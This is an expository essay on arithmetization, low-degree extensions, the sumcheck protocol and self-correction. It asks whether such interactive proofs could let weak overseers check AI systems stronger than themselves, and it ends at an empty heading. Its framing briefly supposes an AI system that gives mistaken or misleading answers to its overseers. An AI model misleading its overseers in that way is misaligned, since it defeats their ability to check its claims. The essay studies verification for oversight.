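# Why natural questions lack low-degree extensions, and what might replace them in AI oversight

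## Arithmetization and low-degree extensions explained

In an interactive proof, a computationally powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim and answers questions about it from a weak but trusted verifier, which decides whether to accept the claim. The verifier may choose its questions at random and compare the replies. Computer scientists introduced the model in the 1980s, and engineers now use its descendants to check computations run on other people's machines. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) surveys these systems.

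When an AI system is better than its overseers at some task, it may give them an answer they could not have produced themselves, and it may be mistaken or misleading them. The overseers need a way for a weak checker to check the claims of a much stronger party. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that the claims a verifier can check in polynomial time, with randomness and interaction, are exactly the claims that a computer can settle in polynomial space. "Polynomial" here means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Since a computer can reuse memory, a computation in polynomial space may run for an exponentially long time, as is typical when working out who wins a game of n moves under perfect play. A verifier with modest means could check the answer to such a question even if the prover had unlimited computing power and lied whenever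 lying helped.

The proof begins by rewriting the question as a polynomial, which the verifier tests at random inputs, almost none of which correspond to a real question. A logical formula can be rewritten mechanically, but nobody has a formula for whether a drug works, a decision was fair or a piece of code is well written. For these questions, it therefore matters what the rewriting provides and where the proof uses it.

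### From yes/no answers to polynomials

Suppose three reviewers a, b and c each vote yes (1) or no (0), and the question is whether the majority votes yes. The eight possible inputs, from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), are the Boolean points, and each represents a way the reviewers could actually vote.

A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. The simplest kind is the integers modulo a prime, where one calculates as usual and keeps only the remainder after dividing by the prime. Modulo 11, for instance, 7 + 6 = 2 and 5 × 7 = 2, and dividing by 2 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 = 1. All the worked arithmetic below is modulo 11. A field point is an input made of any three elements of this field, such as (5,7,2). There are 11³ = 1,331 field points, and only eight are Boolean. In practice, as Thaler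 notes, fields often have between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements, which makes the Boolean points a vanishing fraction of the total.

The degree of a polynomial is the largest total power in any term, so 3x²y + 5y has degree 3. A polynomial extends a yes/no function if it equals the function at every Boolean point. It is a low-degree extension if its degree is also small compared with the size of the field. How small depends on the use, but a degree as large as the field would make the test described below worthless.

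When the question comes as a logical formula, three rules produce an extension gate by gate:

- x AND y becomes xy
- NOT x becomes 1 − x
- x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

Substituting zeros and ones confirms each rule. The third follows from the other two, since "x or y" means that x and y are not both false. Rewriting a formula with these rules is called arithmetization. For example, the majority of a, b and c is "(a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (c AND a)", which the rules turn into 1 − (1 − ab)(1 − bc)(1 − ca), a polynomial of degree 6. The degree is at most the number of times variables appear in the formula, counting repeats, so short formulas have low-degree extensions.

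There is a second route, which needs no formula, only the list of answers. For each Boolean point w, build a weight that equals 1 at w and 0 at every other Boolean point; then add up all the answers, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\tilde f(x_1,\dots,x_v)=\sum_{w\in\{0,1\}^v} f(w)\prod_{i=1}^{v}\bigl(x_iw_i+(1-x_i)(1-w_i)\bigr)$$

At a Boolean point, one weight is 1 and the rest vanish, so the sum returns the original answer. For the majority, only the four patterns with at least two yes votes contribute:

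ab(1 − c) + a(1 − b)c + (1 − a)bc + abc = ab + bc + ca − 2abc.

This polynomial is multilinear, meaning that no variable appears to a power above one, so its degree is at most the number of variables. But the sum has one term for every possible input, so computing it directly is infeasible for a question with many inputs.

Every function on the Boolean points has exactly one multilinear extension. Thaler proves uniqueness by contradiction. If there were two extensions, their difference would be a multilinear polynomial with at least one nonzero term that equals zero at every Boolean point. Take a term with as few variables as possible, and set those variables to 1 and all others to 0. Every other term contains a variable set to 0, so the difference equals the chosen term's coefficient, which contradicts the difference being zero at every Boolean point.

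There are many extensions that are not multilinear, and they differ away from the Boolean points. The multilinear extension of the majority and the one built from the gate rules both give the right answer for every actual vote, but at (5,7,2) the first has the value 7 and the second has the value 8.

### Why one random point is such a strong test

A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most d are therefore equal at no more than d points, because each such point is a root of their difference. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to many variables. Two different polynomials of total degree at most d over a finite field F are equal at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

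The proof is usually by induction on the number of variables. Suppose a variable x occurs in the difference of the two polynomials, and let k be its highest power there. The coefficient of x^k is a polynomial in the remaining variables, of degree at most d − k. If we choose random values for those variables first, this coefficient is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|F|, by induction. If it is nonzero, the difference becomes a polynomial of degree k in x alone, and a random x is a root with probability at most k/|F|. Adding the two bounds shows that the original polynomials agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|.

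This makes small disagreements large. Suppose someone has a table of the majority function with a single mistake, a 0 for the vote (1,1,0) where the right answer is 1. It differs from the correct table at one of eight places, so a checker who looked up a random Boolean point would miss the mistake seven times out of eight. With a hundred inputs and one mistake, the checker would practically never find it. But the multilinear extensions of the two tables differ by ab(1 − c), which is zero only where a = 0, b = 0 or c = 1. Over the integers modulo 11, the extensions therefore differ at 1,000 of the 1,331 points. In a larger field, they differ at almost every point. Thaler describes a low-degree extension as a distance-amplifying encoding for this reason, and adds that other encodings with the same property could in principle replace polynomials in many of these proofs, though polynomials have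 structure that keeps the work of both parties small.

### The sumcheck protocol

The amplification helps only if the verifier can use it without computing the whole polynomial. The sumcheck protocol, from *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), makes this possible. Suppose g is a polynomial in v variables, of degree at most d in each, and the prover claims that the values of g at all 2ᵛ Boolean points add up to H. If g extends a yes/no function, H is the number of inputs with the answer yes (as long as the field is large enough to hold that number). For v = 100, no verifier could do the addition. The protocol checks the claim as follows.

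1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable. It is supposed to be the partial sum in which the first variable stays open and all the others run through 0 and 1.
2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. It then draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover.
3. The claim at stake is now a smaller one: with the first variable fixed at r₁, the sum over the remaining variables equals g₁(r₁). The two parties treat the second variable in the same way, then the third, and so on.
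4. After v rounds every variable has a random value. The prover's last message implies a particular value for g at the point (r₁, …, rᵥ). The verifier evaluates g there for itself and accepts only if the two numbers match.

For the majority polynomial ab + bc + ca − 2abc, the true sum is 4. The table compares an honest prover, who claims 4, with a dishonest one, who claims 5. In both runs, the verifier happens to draw 5, 7 and 2.

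| Round | Honest message | Dishonest message | Verifier's draw | Honest value there | Dishonest value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a + 1 | 3a + 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | b + 5 | 6b + 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8c + 2 | 10c + 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

Every dishonest message passes the check in its own round, because the prover can always choose a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to its current claim. In the first round, 3a + 1 has the values 1 and 4, which add up to the claimed 5. In the second, 6b + 5 has the values 5 and 0, which add up to the 5 carried over from the first. But the prover cannot send the true polynomial, whose values do not add up to the false claim, and a false polynomial agrees with the true one at very few points. So after nearly every draw the prover must defend another false claim, about a sum with one variable fewer. After the last round no variables remain, and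 the verifier calculates the polynomial's value at (5,7,2). The value is 7, so the verifier accepts the honest prover and rejects the dishonest one, whose messages imply 0.

A prover with a false claim escapes detection only if, in some round, the random draw is a point where the false and true polynomials have the same value. The probability of this is at most d/|F| in each round, and so at most vd/|F| overall. Soundness is the guarantee that a false claim passes only with small probability, whatever the prover does. In the example, the bound is 3/11. The dishonest prover in the table would have escaped detection if any of the three draws had been 0, which happens about a quarter of the time. A field of 11 elements is far too small for a serious check; with 2¹²⁸ elements, the bound becomes 3/2¹²⁸.

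In the first three steps, the verifier only checks the prover's messages against each other, without using the original question. Thaler points out that it can carry out every round without knowing the polynomial, as long as it has bounds on the degrees and can later obtain the polynomial's value at one random point. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, make the same observation about the protocol of Lund and colleagues, where the verifier uses its description of the polynomial only in the last step. The exchange is therefore connected to the original question only by the extension's value at a random field point. That point is almost certainly not Boolean. Even in the toy field, 1,323 of the 1,331 possible points correspond to no combination of votes that three reviewers could cast. A verifier that has a formula can easily compute the value by evaluating the arithmetized gates one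 after another on field elements, but a verifier without one has to get the value some other way.

Counting the yes answers is already a hard problem, but PSPACE also contains questions with alternating quantifiers, of the form "for every move of mine there is a reply such that for every next move …". According to the Boston University course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, thirteen days in December 1989 separated the result of Lund and colleagues from Shamir's. The extension is natural at first sight. "There is" becomes a sum over the values 0 and 1, "for every" becomes a product, and the verifier checks g₁(0) × g₁(1) in place of g₁(0) + g₁(1) where the quantifier calls for it. The trouble is that each product can double the degree, and after many quantifiers the prover's messages would be exponentially long. The notes get round this with the fact that x² = x whenever x is 0 or 1. After each quantifier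 one can replace the polynomial F, for each variable x in turn, by

x · F(with x = 1) + (1 − x) · F(with x = 0),

which has the same values at Boolean points but contains x to the first power only. The verifier checks these replacements by the same method of random draws, and at the end it again needs one value of the arithmetized formula at one random field point.

The result surprised the people who worked on it. Lund and colleagues recall that theorists had generally believed interactive proofs could do little more than conventional proofs, which a verifier only reads.

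### Recovering one answer from four others

Low degree also makes it possible to compute any value of a polynomial from a few others. Suppose a program for the majority polynomial gives wrong values at a minority of field points, and nobody knows which. If someone wants the value at (1,1,0), which represents two yes votes and one no, running the program on that point is risky because it may be one of the bad ones.

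Instead, choose a random direction, say (4,6,2), and move along the line (1,1,0) + t(4,6,2), asking for the value at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| t | Point (modulo 11) | Value of ab + bc + ca − 2abc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5,7,2) | 7 |
| 2 | (9,2,4) | 6 |
| 3 | (2,8,6) | 5 |
| 4 | (6,3,8) | 0 |

The majority polynomial has degree 3, so along any line it becomes a polynomial h(t) of degree at most 3, and four values determine such a polynomial completely. One could reconstruct it (it is 1 + 10t + 4t² + 3t³) and read off the constant term. There is also a shortcut. For every polynomial of degree at most 3,

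h(0) = 4h(1) − 6h(2) + 4h(3) − h(4).

Here that gives 4(7) − 6(6) + 4(5) − 0 = 28 − 36 + 20 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. This is the correct answer, a yes majority, obtained without querying (1,1,0) or any other real vote. The multipliers 4, −6, 4 and −1 depend only on the choice of t and are the same for every polynomial of this degree.

Each of the four points is, on its own, a uniformly random field point, because adding a nonzero multiple t of a uniformly random direction to any fixed starting point gives a uniformly random point. But the four points are strongly related. Any two of them determine the line, and doubling (5,7,2) and subtracting (9,2,4) gives the starting point, (1,1,0).

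A procedure like this, which computes the answer to any one question from answers to questions that are each uniformly random, is called a random self-reduction. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 points on a line, so the field must have more than d + 1 elements to supply enough non-zero values of t. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, call this method the "low-degree polynomial trick". Anyone who can compute such a polynomial at nearly all points can therefore compute it at every point, so the hard inputs cannot be confined to a small fraction of the points.

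Using the reduction to repair a faulty program is called self-correction. *Lecture 16* (Sudan, Redlich and Saraf, 2007) shows that if the program is wrong at a fraction δ of all field points, each query gets a wrong answer with probability δ, so the chance that at least one of the d + 1 queries does is at most (d + 1)δ. One wrong answer spoils an attempt. If the program had given 7 instead of 6 at t = 2, the shortcut would have produced 6, which is not a vote. When δ is small, repeating the reduction with fresh directions and taking the most common result corrects such errors.

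A program that is wrong at all eight Boolean points and right everywhere else gives a false answer to every real question. But it errs at only 8 of 1,331 field points, so each attempt at self-correction fails with probability at most 32/1,331, or about 2.4%, and a few repetitions recover all eight true answers. This requires the program's answers to be fixed in advance, because a party that sees all four queries together can recognize the line and coordinate its replies.

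According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), Goldwasser and Micali first defined random self-reducibility in 1984 to show that certain encryption schemes are as hard to break on average as in the worst case. Beaver and Feigenbaum then found the construction with the line while looking for ways to use powerful computers without revealing the question to them. Lipton restated it for polynomials, and Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed the theory of self-correcting programs. Lund and colleagues credit the papers by Lipton and by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld with inspiring their protocol.

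In the majority example, the polynomial has the self-reduction, not the yes/no function it extends. That function is defined at only eight points, and all four queries were at other points. Feigenbaum and Fortnow distinguish the two cases. Any yes/no function reduces in this way to its multilinear extension, but such a reduction from a function to itself is much rarer. Parity, or whether a string has an odd number of ones, has one. One can flip a random selection of the bits, query the parity of the result and of the selection separately, and add the two answers modulo 2. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that the NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, have no self-reduction with all queries chosen in advance unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Most theorists believe this hierarchy, a sequence of ever harder complexity classes,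 is infinite.

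## Why an extension always exists and can rarely be evaluated

The weighted sum requires only a list of answers, so every yes/no function has a multilinear extension, wherever its answers come from. Suppose a clinic describes patients by 20 tick-boxes, and a panel of doctors decides, for each of the 1,048,576 ways to fill in the form, whether to prescribe a certain drug. The panel's decisions have a multilinear extension of degree at most 20, and would have one even if the doctors had tossed coins. So empirical questions and questions of judgment do, strictly speaking, have low-degree extensions, but for most such questions nobody can find out the extension's value at the points where a proof needs it.

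### Four requirements

A verifier can use an extension in an interactive proof only if all of the following hold:

1. The parties agree on how to encode each question as a string of bits.
2. The verifier has a source it trusts for the values at field points.
3. The degree is small compared with the size of the field.
4. Evaluating the extension at a field point is affordable.

The polynomial depends on how the inputs are encoded. In the example of the three reviewers, one could replace the first reviewer's vote a with a bit d, which is 1 when the first two reviewers disagree. The majority is then b if they agree and c if they disagree, so the extension becomes (1 − d)b + dc, which has degree 2 instead of 3. At the field point (5,7,2), it equals 4 modulo 11, while the original extension equals 7. Two honest parties who used different encodings would agree on the result of every actual vote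 but get different values at most field points.

An encoding could even include the right answer as an extra bit in each question's string. The extension would then be that bit alone, with degree 1, but nobody could encode a question without already knowing its answer. A low degree is only useful if people can encode a question before answering it.

The degree is rarely the obstacle. A text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, is a string of 8,000 bits, so any yes/no question about such texts has an extension of degree at most 8,000. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the Schwartz-Zippel bound for that degree is 8,000/2¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹¹⁵, and a larger field would make it smaller. Degree matters more in self-correction, where recovering one value would take 8,001 others, and the method fails unless the error rate is well below one in 8,000.

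The trusted source is harder to find. The sumcheck protocol ends with the verifier needing the extension's value at a random field point, and a dishonest prover would report whatever value fits its last message. Repeating the protocol to prove this value doesn't remove the need for a trusted source. The value at a field point r is a sum, over all Boolean points, of each answer times its weight at r, so the two parties could run the sumcheck protocol on this new sum. But that run, like any after it, also ends with the verifier needing the extension's value at a random field point.

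### A formula and a list of answers

A short formula meets all four requirements. Juma, Rackoff and colleagues (2007), in *The Black-Box Query Complexity of Polynomial Summation*, work through the case of a 3-CNF formula, which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of up to three variables or negated variables. The polynomial that extends it is about as long as the formula and contains no constants except 1 and −1, so a verifier can evaluate it in any field. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the degree is at most 1,200, and the verifier can compute the value at any field point with 1,199 multiplications and some subtractions. A list of the formula's answers on every input would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰.

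Aaronson and Wigderson describe arithmetization as "promoting" a formula's gates to arithmetic operations, rather than treating the formula as a black box. The rules for AND, OR and NOT apply to gates, so a person who has only the answers, without the gates, cannot apply the rules.

Arithmetization also works for computations that reuse intermediate results, with one adjustment. If every layer of a circuit multiplies two results from the layer before, the degree can double each time, and after 128 layers it could be as large as a field of 2¹²⁸ elements. Aaronson and Wigderson instead give each gate g a variable of its own and add a condition that the gate's output is correct. For an AND gate with inputs i and j, the condition is

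$$x_g x_i x_j+(1-x_g)(1-x_i x_j),$$

which, at Boolean points, equals 1 if x_g is the AND of the two inputs and 0 if it is not. For AND gates, the product of all the conditions has degree at most three times the number of gates. For each input, exactly one setting of the gate variables satisfies every condition, so the extra variables do not change the number of yes answers.

This covers anything a computer can compute in reasonable time from the bits of the question. It fails at a gate such as "would this panel prescribe the drug?", because nobody can write down what happens inside it. The rest of the circuit turns into arithmetic without difficulty, but the verifier still needs that gate's value at a field point.

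### How one answer affects almost every value

Without a formula, we have to evaluate the extension as a weighted sum over all Boolean points. To see how much each answer matters, suppose we flip the answer at a single Boolean point w. The extension then changes by plus or minus the weight of w. This weight is a product of one factor per coordinate, xᵢ where the bit of w is 1 and 1 − xᵢ where it is 0, so it is zero only if some factor is zero. Each factor is zero at exactly one field element, either 0 or 1, which a random coordinate avoids with probability 1 − 1/|F|. Since the coordinates are independent, the flip changes the extension at a fraction (1 − 1/|F|)ⁿ of all field points. For the clinic's 20 tick-boxes and a field of 101 elements, this is (100/101)²⁰, or 82%. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, it is practically all of them.

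In the majority example, flipping the answer at (0,0,0), so that three no votes count as a yes majority, adds (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) to the polynomial. At (5,7,2) this term is (−4)(−6)(−1) = −24, which is 9 modulo 11, so the polynomial's value changes from 7 to 16, which is 5 modulo 11. A clearly wrong answer for one vote therefore changes the value at a point with no visible connection to that vote.

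Each coordinate that equals 0 or 1 gives half of the Boolean points a weight of zero, so the value at a field point with k such coordinates depends on 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ answers. At a Boolean point, k = n and only one answer matters. If no coordinate is 0 or 1, all 2ⁿ answers matter. This is true of a fraction (1 − 2/|F|)ⁿ of field points, or 67% for the clinic. At any of these points, someone who knew 1,048,575 of the panel's 1,048,576 decisions would still have two possible values and no way to choose between them.

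Sampling does not solve this problem. A few thousand randomly chosen forms would give a good estimate of how often the panel prescribes the drug, but a finite field has no useful notion of a value being nearly right. A verifier that compares two field elements rejects a value that is off by one just as it rejects any other wrong value.

The protocols depend on this sensitivity to catch a single wrong answer, but it also prevents anyone from working out a typical value from a modest number of answers.

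### One value that counts all the yes answers

At the point (1/2, …, 1/2), the factors xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ are both 1/2. Every Boolean point then has the same weight, 1/2ⁿ, and the value of the multilinear extension is the number of yes answers divided by 2ⁿ. Juma and colleagues observed that a single value therefore reveals the sum of all the answers:

$$\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\tilde f(x)=2^n\,\tilde f\left(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12\right).$$

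This holds in every field that contains 1/2, which means every field where 1 + 1 is not 0. In arithmetic modulo a prime, the result is the count modulo that prime, so the prime must exceed 2ⁿ for the result to always determine the count.

Modulo 11, 1/2 is 6. At (6,6,6), the majority polynomial ab + bc + ca − 2abc has the value 6, and 8 × 6 = 48, which is 4 modulo 11, the number of ways three reviewers can produce a yes majority. In the clinic's case, with a large enough prime, one could work out how many of the 1,048,576 forms lead to a prescription from the value at the single point where every coordinate is 1/2, so whoever supplied that value would need to know the total.

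The observation applies only to the multilinear extension. The polynomial that the gate rules produce for the majority, 1 − (1 − ab)(1 − bc)(1 − ca), equals 9 at (6,6,6), and 8 × 9 = 72, which is 6 modulo 11, not the right count. A formula therefore gives the verifier an extension without extra work, but usually not the multilinear one. Juma and colleagues note that if arithmetization always produced multilinear polynomials, counting the solutions of a formula would be easy. Even for 3-CNF formulas in which no variable occurs in more than three clauses, the best polynomial they could obtain efficiently had degree 2 in each variable.

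Solutions can be counted faster than theorists had assumed. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, even deciding whether a 3-CNF formula has a solution takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that also counts the solutions, in time that grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c. OpenAI's algorithm counts them for clauses of any fixed length. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, the main factor in its running time is 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), which still grows faster than any polynomial. These algorithms need a formula, so if we have only a list of answers, we must read all 2ⁿ entries, because each one affects the value at (1/2, …, 1/2).

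### What values at other points would be worth

Suppose somebody did supply trusted values at field points. Aaronson and Wigderson asked how much a verifier could learn from them without a prover's help. In their model, an algorithm may query a low-degree extension at any point and must decide whether any of the 2ⁿ answers is yes. If the extension is multilinear and the field is a large enough prime field, one query at (1/2, …, 1/2) is enough. But if the extension may have degree 2 in each variable, a deterministic algorithm needs 2ⁿ queries in the worst case, as many as it would need to read every answer.

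Suppose the algorithm has queried fewer than 2ⁿ points and received 0 each time. The proof constructs a polynomial that is 0 at all those points but for which the correct answer is yes.

- A multilinear polynomial has 2ⁿ free coefficients, and being zero at the queried points imposes fewer than 2ⁿ linear conditions. So some multilinear polynomial m is zero at every queried point and equals 1 at some Boolean point w.
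- At the other Boolean points m may have values that are neither 0 nor 1. Multiplying m by the weight of w makes it 0 at all of them and leaves it equal to 1 at w.
- The product has degree at most 2 in each variable, is zero wherever the algorithm looked, and extends a function with exactly one yes. The zero polynomial fits the same replies and extends a function with none.

Randomized algorithms hardly do better. If an adversary hides a single yes at random and then picks a random extension of degree at most 2 in each variable, an algorithm that has made t queries has found the yes with probability at most t/2ⁿ. Juma and colleagues independently proved that computing the sum also takes 2ⁿ queries. The number of queries rises from one to 2ⁿ because the higher degree allows more freedom in choosing the extension. With three variables, a polynomial of degree at most 2 in each has 27 coefficients,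 and the eight answers fix only eight dimensions, which leaves 19 free.

Multilinear extensions are not generally so informative either. One example is the problem of deciding whether, among pairs of questions that differ only in the first bit, any pair has two yes answers. Aaronson and Wigderson proved that this takes on the order of 2ⁿ/(n log|F|) queries, even for a randomized algorithm that can query the multilinear extension. They imagined two people, Alice and Bob, each holding the list of answers for one value of the first bit. Any value of the extension is a weighted sum of the answers, so each can compute their part of the sum and send it to the other. An algorithm that made few queries would therefore let them solve the problem by exchanging few bits. Earlier work had shown that they must exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of their lists.

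Aaronson and Wigderson thought this method gave "more contrived" bounds than their direct construction. Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, applied it to a different communication problem. They showed that a limit on proof techniques holds for multilinear extensions, where Aaronson and Wigderson had shown it only for extensions of degree 2 in each variable.

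All these bounds apply to an algorithm working without a prover. A verifier with a prover can check the count of yes answers using a single trusted value, because the prover does the exponential work. The bounds therefore do not rule out interactive proofs, but they do rule out an arrangement that would take less computation, in which the overseer has no prover and relies on a few well-chosen field points.

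### Low degree does not make a polynomial easy to compute

Even a polynomial with a simple definition and a low degree may take too much computation to evaluate. The standard example is the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of n entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. If the entries are zeros and ones that record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

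The permanent is a multilinear polynomial of degree n in n² variables. The determinant is the same except that some of its products have a minus sign, as in ad − bc, and computers calculate it quickly. But Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. For n = 20, the permanent's definition has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. Better methods take around 2ⁿ steps, the best known bound according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

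Valiant also conjectured that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent, which is known as VP ≠ VNP. An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants and can only add and multiply, but it can reuse earlier results any number of times. The conjecture remained open until November 23, 2026, when Anthropic and, later the same day, OpenAI released proofs found by AI systems, along with versions that a computer can check. Anthropic's proof shows that the circuits must have size at least 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial. OpenAI's proof gives the same bound with 5/4 instead of 4/3. Aaronson reports that both bounds apply in all fields except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

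The proofs leave a wide gap between the lower bound and 2ⁿ, and they apply only to circuits that add and multiply, whereas an ordinary computer can also manipulate the individual bits of the numbers. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow points out that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result does not show that computing the permanent is hard for ordinary computers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that P versus NP was still open in early December 2026.

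A verifier can check the value of a polynomial of this kind even when it is hard to compute. VNP consists of polynomials that can be written as a sum, over exponentially many Boolean points, of another polynomial that a small circuit computes. The prover can therefore compute the permanent and prove its value with the sumcheck protocol, which ends with the verifier evaluating the small circuit. The panel's decisions have no such circuit for the verifier to evaluate, so even a prover with unlimited computing power could not make up for its absence.

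## What an answer outside the meaningful domain could mean

A random field point stands for a real question only if each of its n coordinates is 0 or 1. The chance of that is (2/|F|)ⁿ, or about 10⁻³⁴ for the clinic's 20 tick-boxes and a field of 101 elements.

Self-correction recovers a decision from answers at random field points. The extension of the panel's decisions has degree at most 20, so each recovery takes 21 queries, and the chance that any of them is a form somebody could fill in is about 2 × 10⁻³³. The standard theorem, as stated in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026), requires answers that agree with the polynomial on at least three quarters of all field points. A panel that decides every real case correctly and guesses at the other points would agree with the polynomial on about 1% of all points. The method therefore needs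 a respondent who also answers reliably at points that don't yet represent meaningful questions.

Perhaps somebody could give these questions a meaning that would let a doctor answer them. A value other than 0 or 1 might be a probability, a degree of truth, or a blend of two inputs inside a language model.

### Probabilities

Game theorists have long used the multilinear extension over the real numbers. A game here assigns a value to every coalition of players. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) treats each coalition as a corner of a cube and extends these values to the cube's interior. One can read a coordinate between 0 and 1 as the probability that a player joins the coalition, independently of the others. The polynomial's value is then the expected value of the coalition.

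For example, if the three reviewers vote yes with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, the majority polynomial ab + bc + ca − 2abc gives 0.35 + 0.14 + 0.10 − 0.14 = 0.45, which is the chance of a yes majority. The extension also helps in computing the Shapley value, a standard measure of each player's contribution. This value is the average rate at which the polynomial grows with that player's probability as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. For each reviewer, the rate is 2t − 2t² when all the probabilities equal t, which averages 1/3.

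This reading gives every point of the cube a meaning, and the clinic's panel could answer such questions by looking only at ordinary forms. Someone would tick each box at random, independently and with the given probability, then average the panel's decisions over many forms. With 10,000 forms, the standard error is at most 0.005. The average estimates a well-defined quantity, though not the prescription rate among actual patients, whose characteristics are correlated. When every probability is 1/2, that quantity is the share of all possible forms that lead to a prescription.

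In a finite field, arithmetic with fractions still works, but an element no longer identifies a single probability. Modulo 11, the fraction 3/5 is the element 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 = 3. The same element is also 1/9 and 7/8. The field point (5,7,2) could stand for the probabilities (3/5, 2/5, 1/6), which produce a yes majority 33% of the time, or for (7/8, 8/9, 3/7), which produce one 87% of the time. The polynomial equals 7 in both cases.

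No element lies between 0 and 1 either. If 0 were less than 1 in an order that respects addition, adding 1 repeatedly would give 1 < 2, 2 < 3 and so on up to 10 < 11. Since 11 equals 0 in this field, 0 would then be less than itself, which is impossible.

Assigning meanings to field elements by convention would help at very few random points. Modulo 101, the 33 fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators up to 10 are all different elements, so each of these elements could stand for its fraction. A random point would have all 20 coordinates among these elements only about twice in ten billion draws. Even at those points, the panel would have to supply an exact probability, because nearly equal probabilities become unrelated elements. Modulo 11, for example, 9/20 is 1 and 4/9 is 9.

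*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano et al.) points out that approximate equality only makes sense where there is a distance between values. One can define a distance on a finite field by setting any two different elements one unit apart, but the paper's approximate sumcheck protocol then becomes the exact one.

### Degrees of truth

The rules for AND, OR and NOT look like a logic of partial truth, which again gives the points of the cube a meaning. If "this function is readable" is true to degree 0.7 and "this function is well tested" to degree 0.5, then "readable and well tested" is true to degree 0.35. But some results are odd. "Readable and readable" gets 0.49, less than "readable" alone, and "readable or not readable" gets 0.79, although it should be certain. Equivalent formulas can also get different values. At the point (0.5, 0.7, 0.2), the gate rules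 give the formula for the majority 0.497, while the multilinear polynomial gives 0.45.

The multilinear extension removes these oddities by replacing x² with x, but it introduces another. Two separate claims that are each true to degree 0.7 get 0.49 when joined by AND, while a claim joined with itself gets 0.7, so the degrees of two claims no longer determine the degree of their conjunction. Some logics use the smaller of the two degrees for AND. That gives "readable and readable" the right degree, but the smaller of two numbers is not a polynomial in them, so a verifier could not use it.

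Some of the algebra of half-truth carries over to a finite field. Modulo 11, 1/2 is 6, and 6 is its own negation, since 1 − 6 = −5 = 6. AND is multiplication, so "6 AND 6" is 36, which reduces to 3. But there is no fact about whether 3 is less true than 6, so a programmer rating readability on a scale would have no way to choose between the elements.

Proof systems use the gate rules without any such interpretation. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) turn formulas into polynomials over the complex numbers and evaluate them at points where a bit may have the value (1 − i)/2. Their protocol requires the polynomial to be correct only at the points that represent actual bits.

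### Blends inside a language model

A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, its embedding. An experimenter can also feed the model a list partway between two embeddings, which corresponds to no word.

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, did this with six open models from the Llama, Phi, Gemma and Mistral families. They blended "apples" with "bananas" in varying proportions and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. The prediction changed smoothly from yes to no as the share of bananas grew. The model always answered yes when asked whether the blend was a fruit. When asked for the blend's most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models went from red to green to yellow. The researchers also reduced the weight that the models gave to repeated words. With four "apple"s in a sentence, Llama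 3 counted one, two, three or four fruits, depending on the weight. Over 200 counting tasks, the models gave almost three times as many different answers as they would have if the change had no effect.

Marro and colleagues conclude that models assign meanings to such inputs, but that these meanings don't match human intuition. The green fruit may be less strange than it sounds, since both apples and bananas can be green. The experiments show smooth transitions, which is a much weaker property than low degree. Four values of a degree-3 polynomial determine all its others, but a smooth curve through the same four points can take any value elsewhere.

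The answers also can't be judged right or wrong, because there is nothing to check them against. No doctor can examine a patient whose description is 40% one text and 60% another, so the model's answer about that patient shows only how the network behaves.

Embeddings are lists of real numbers, so a random element of a finite field does not represent a blend of embeddings. Engineers can do a network's arithmetic in a finite field and extend that computation like any other circuit. But a proof built on that extension shows only that the network produced a certain output, not that the output is correct.

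### How errors grow over the real numbers

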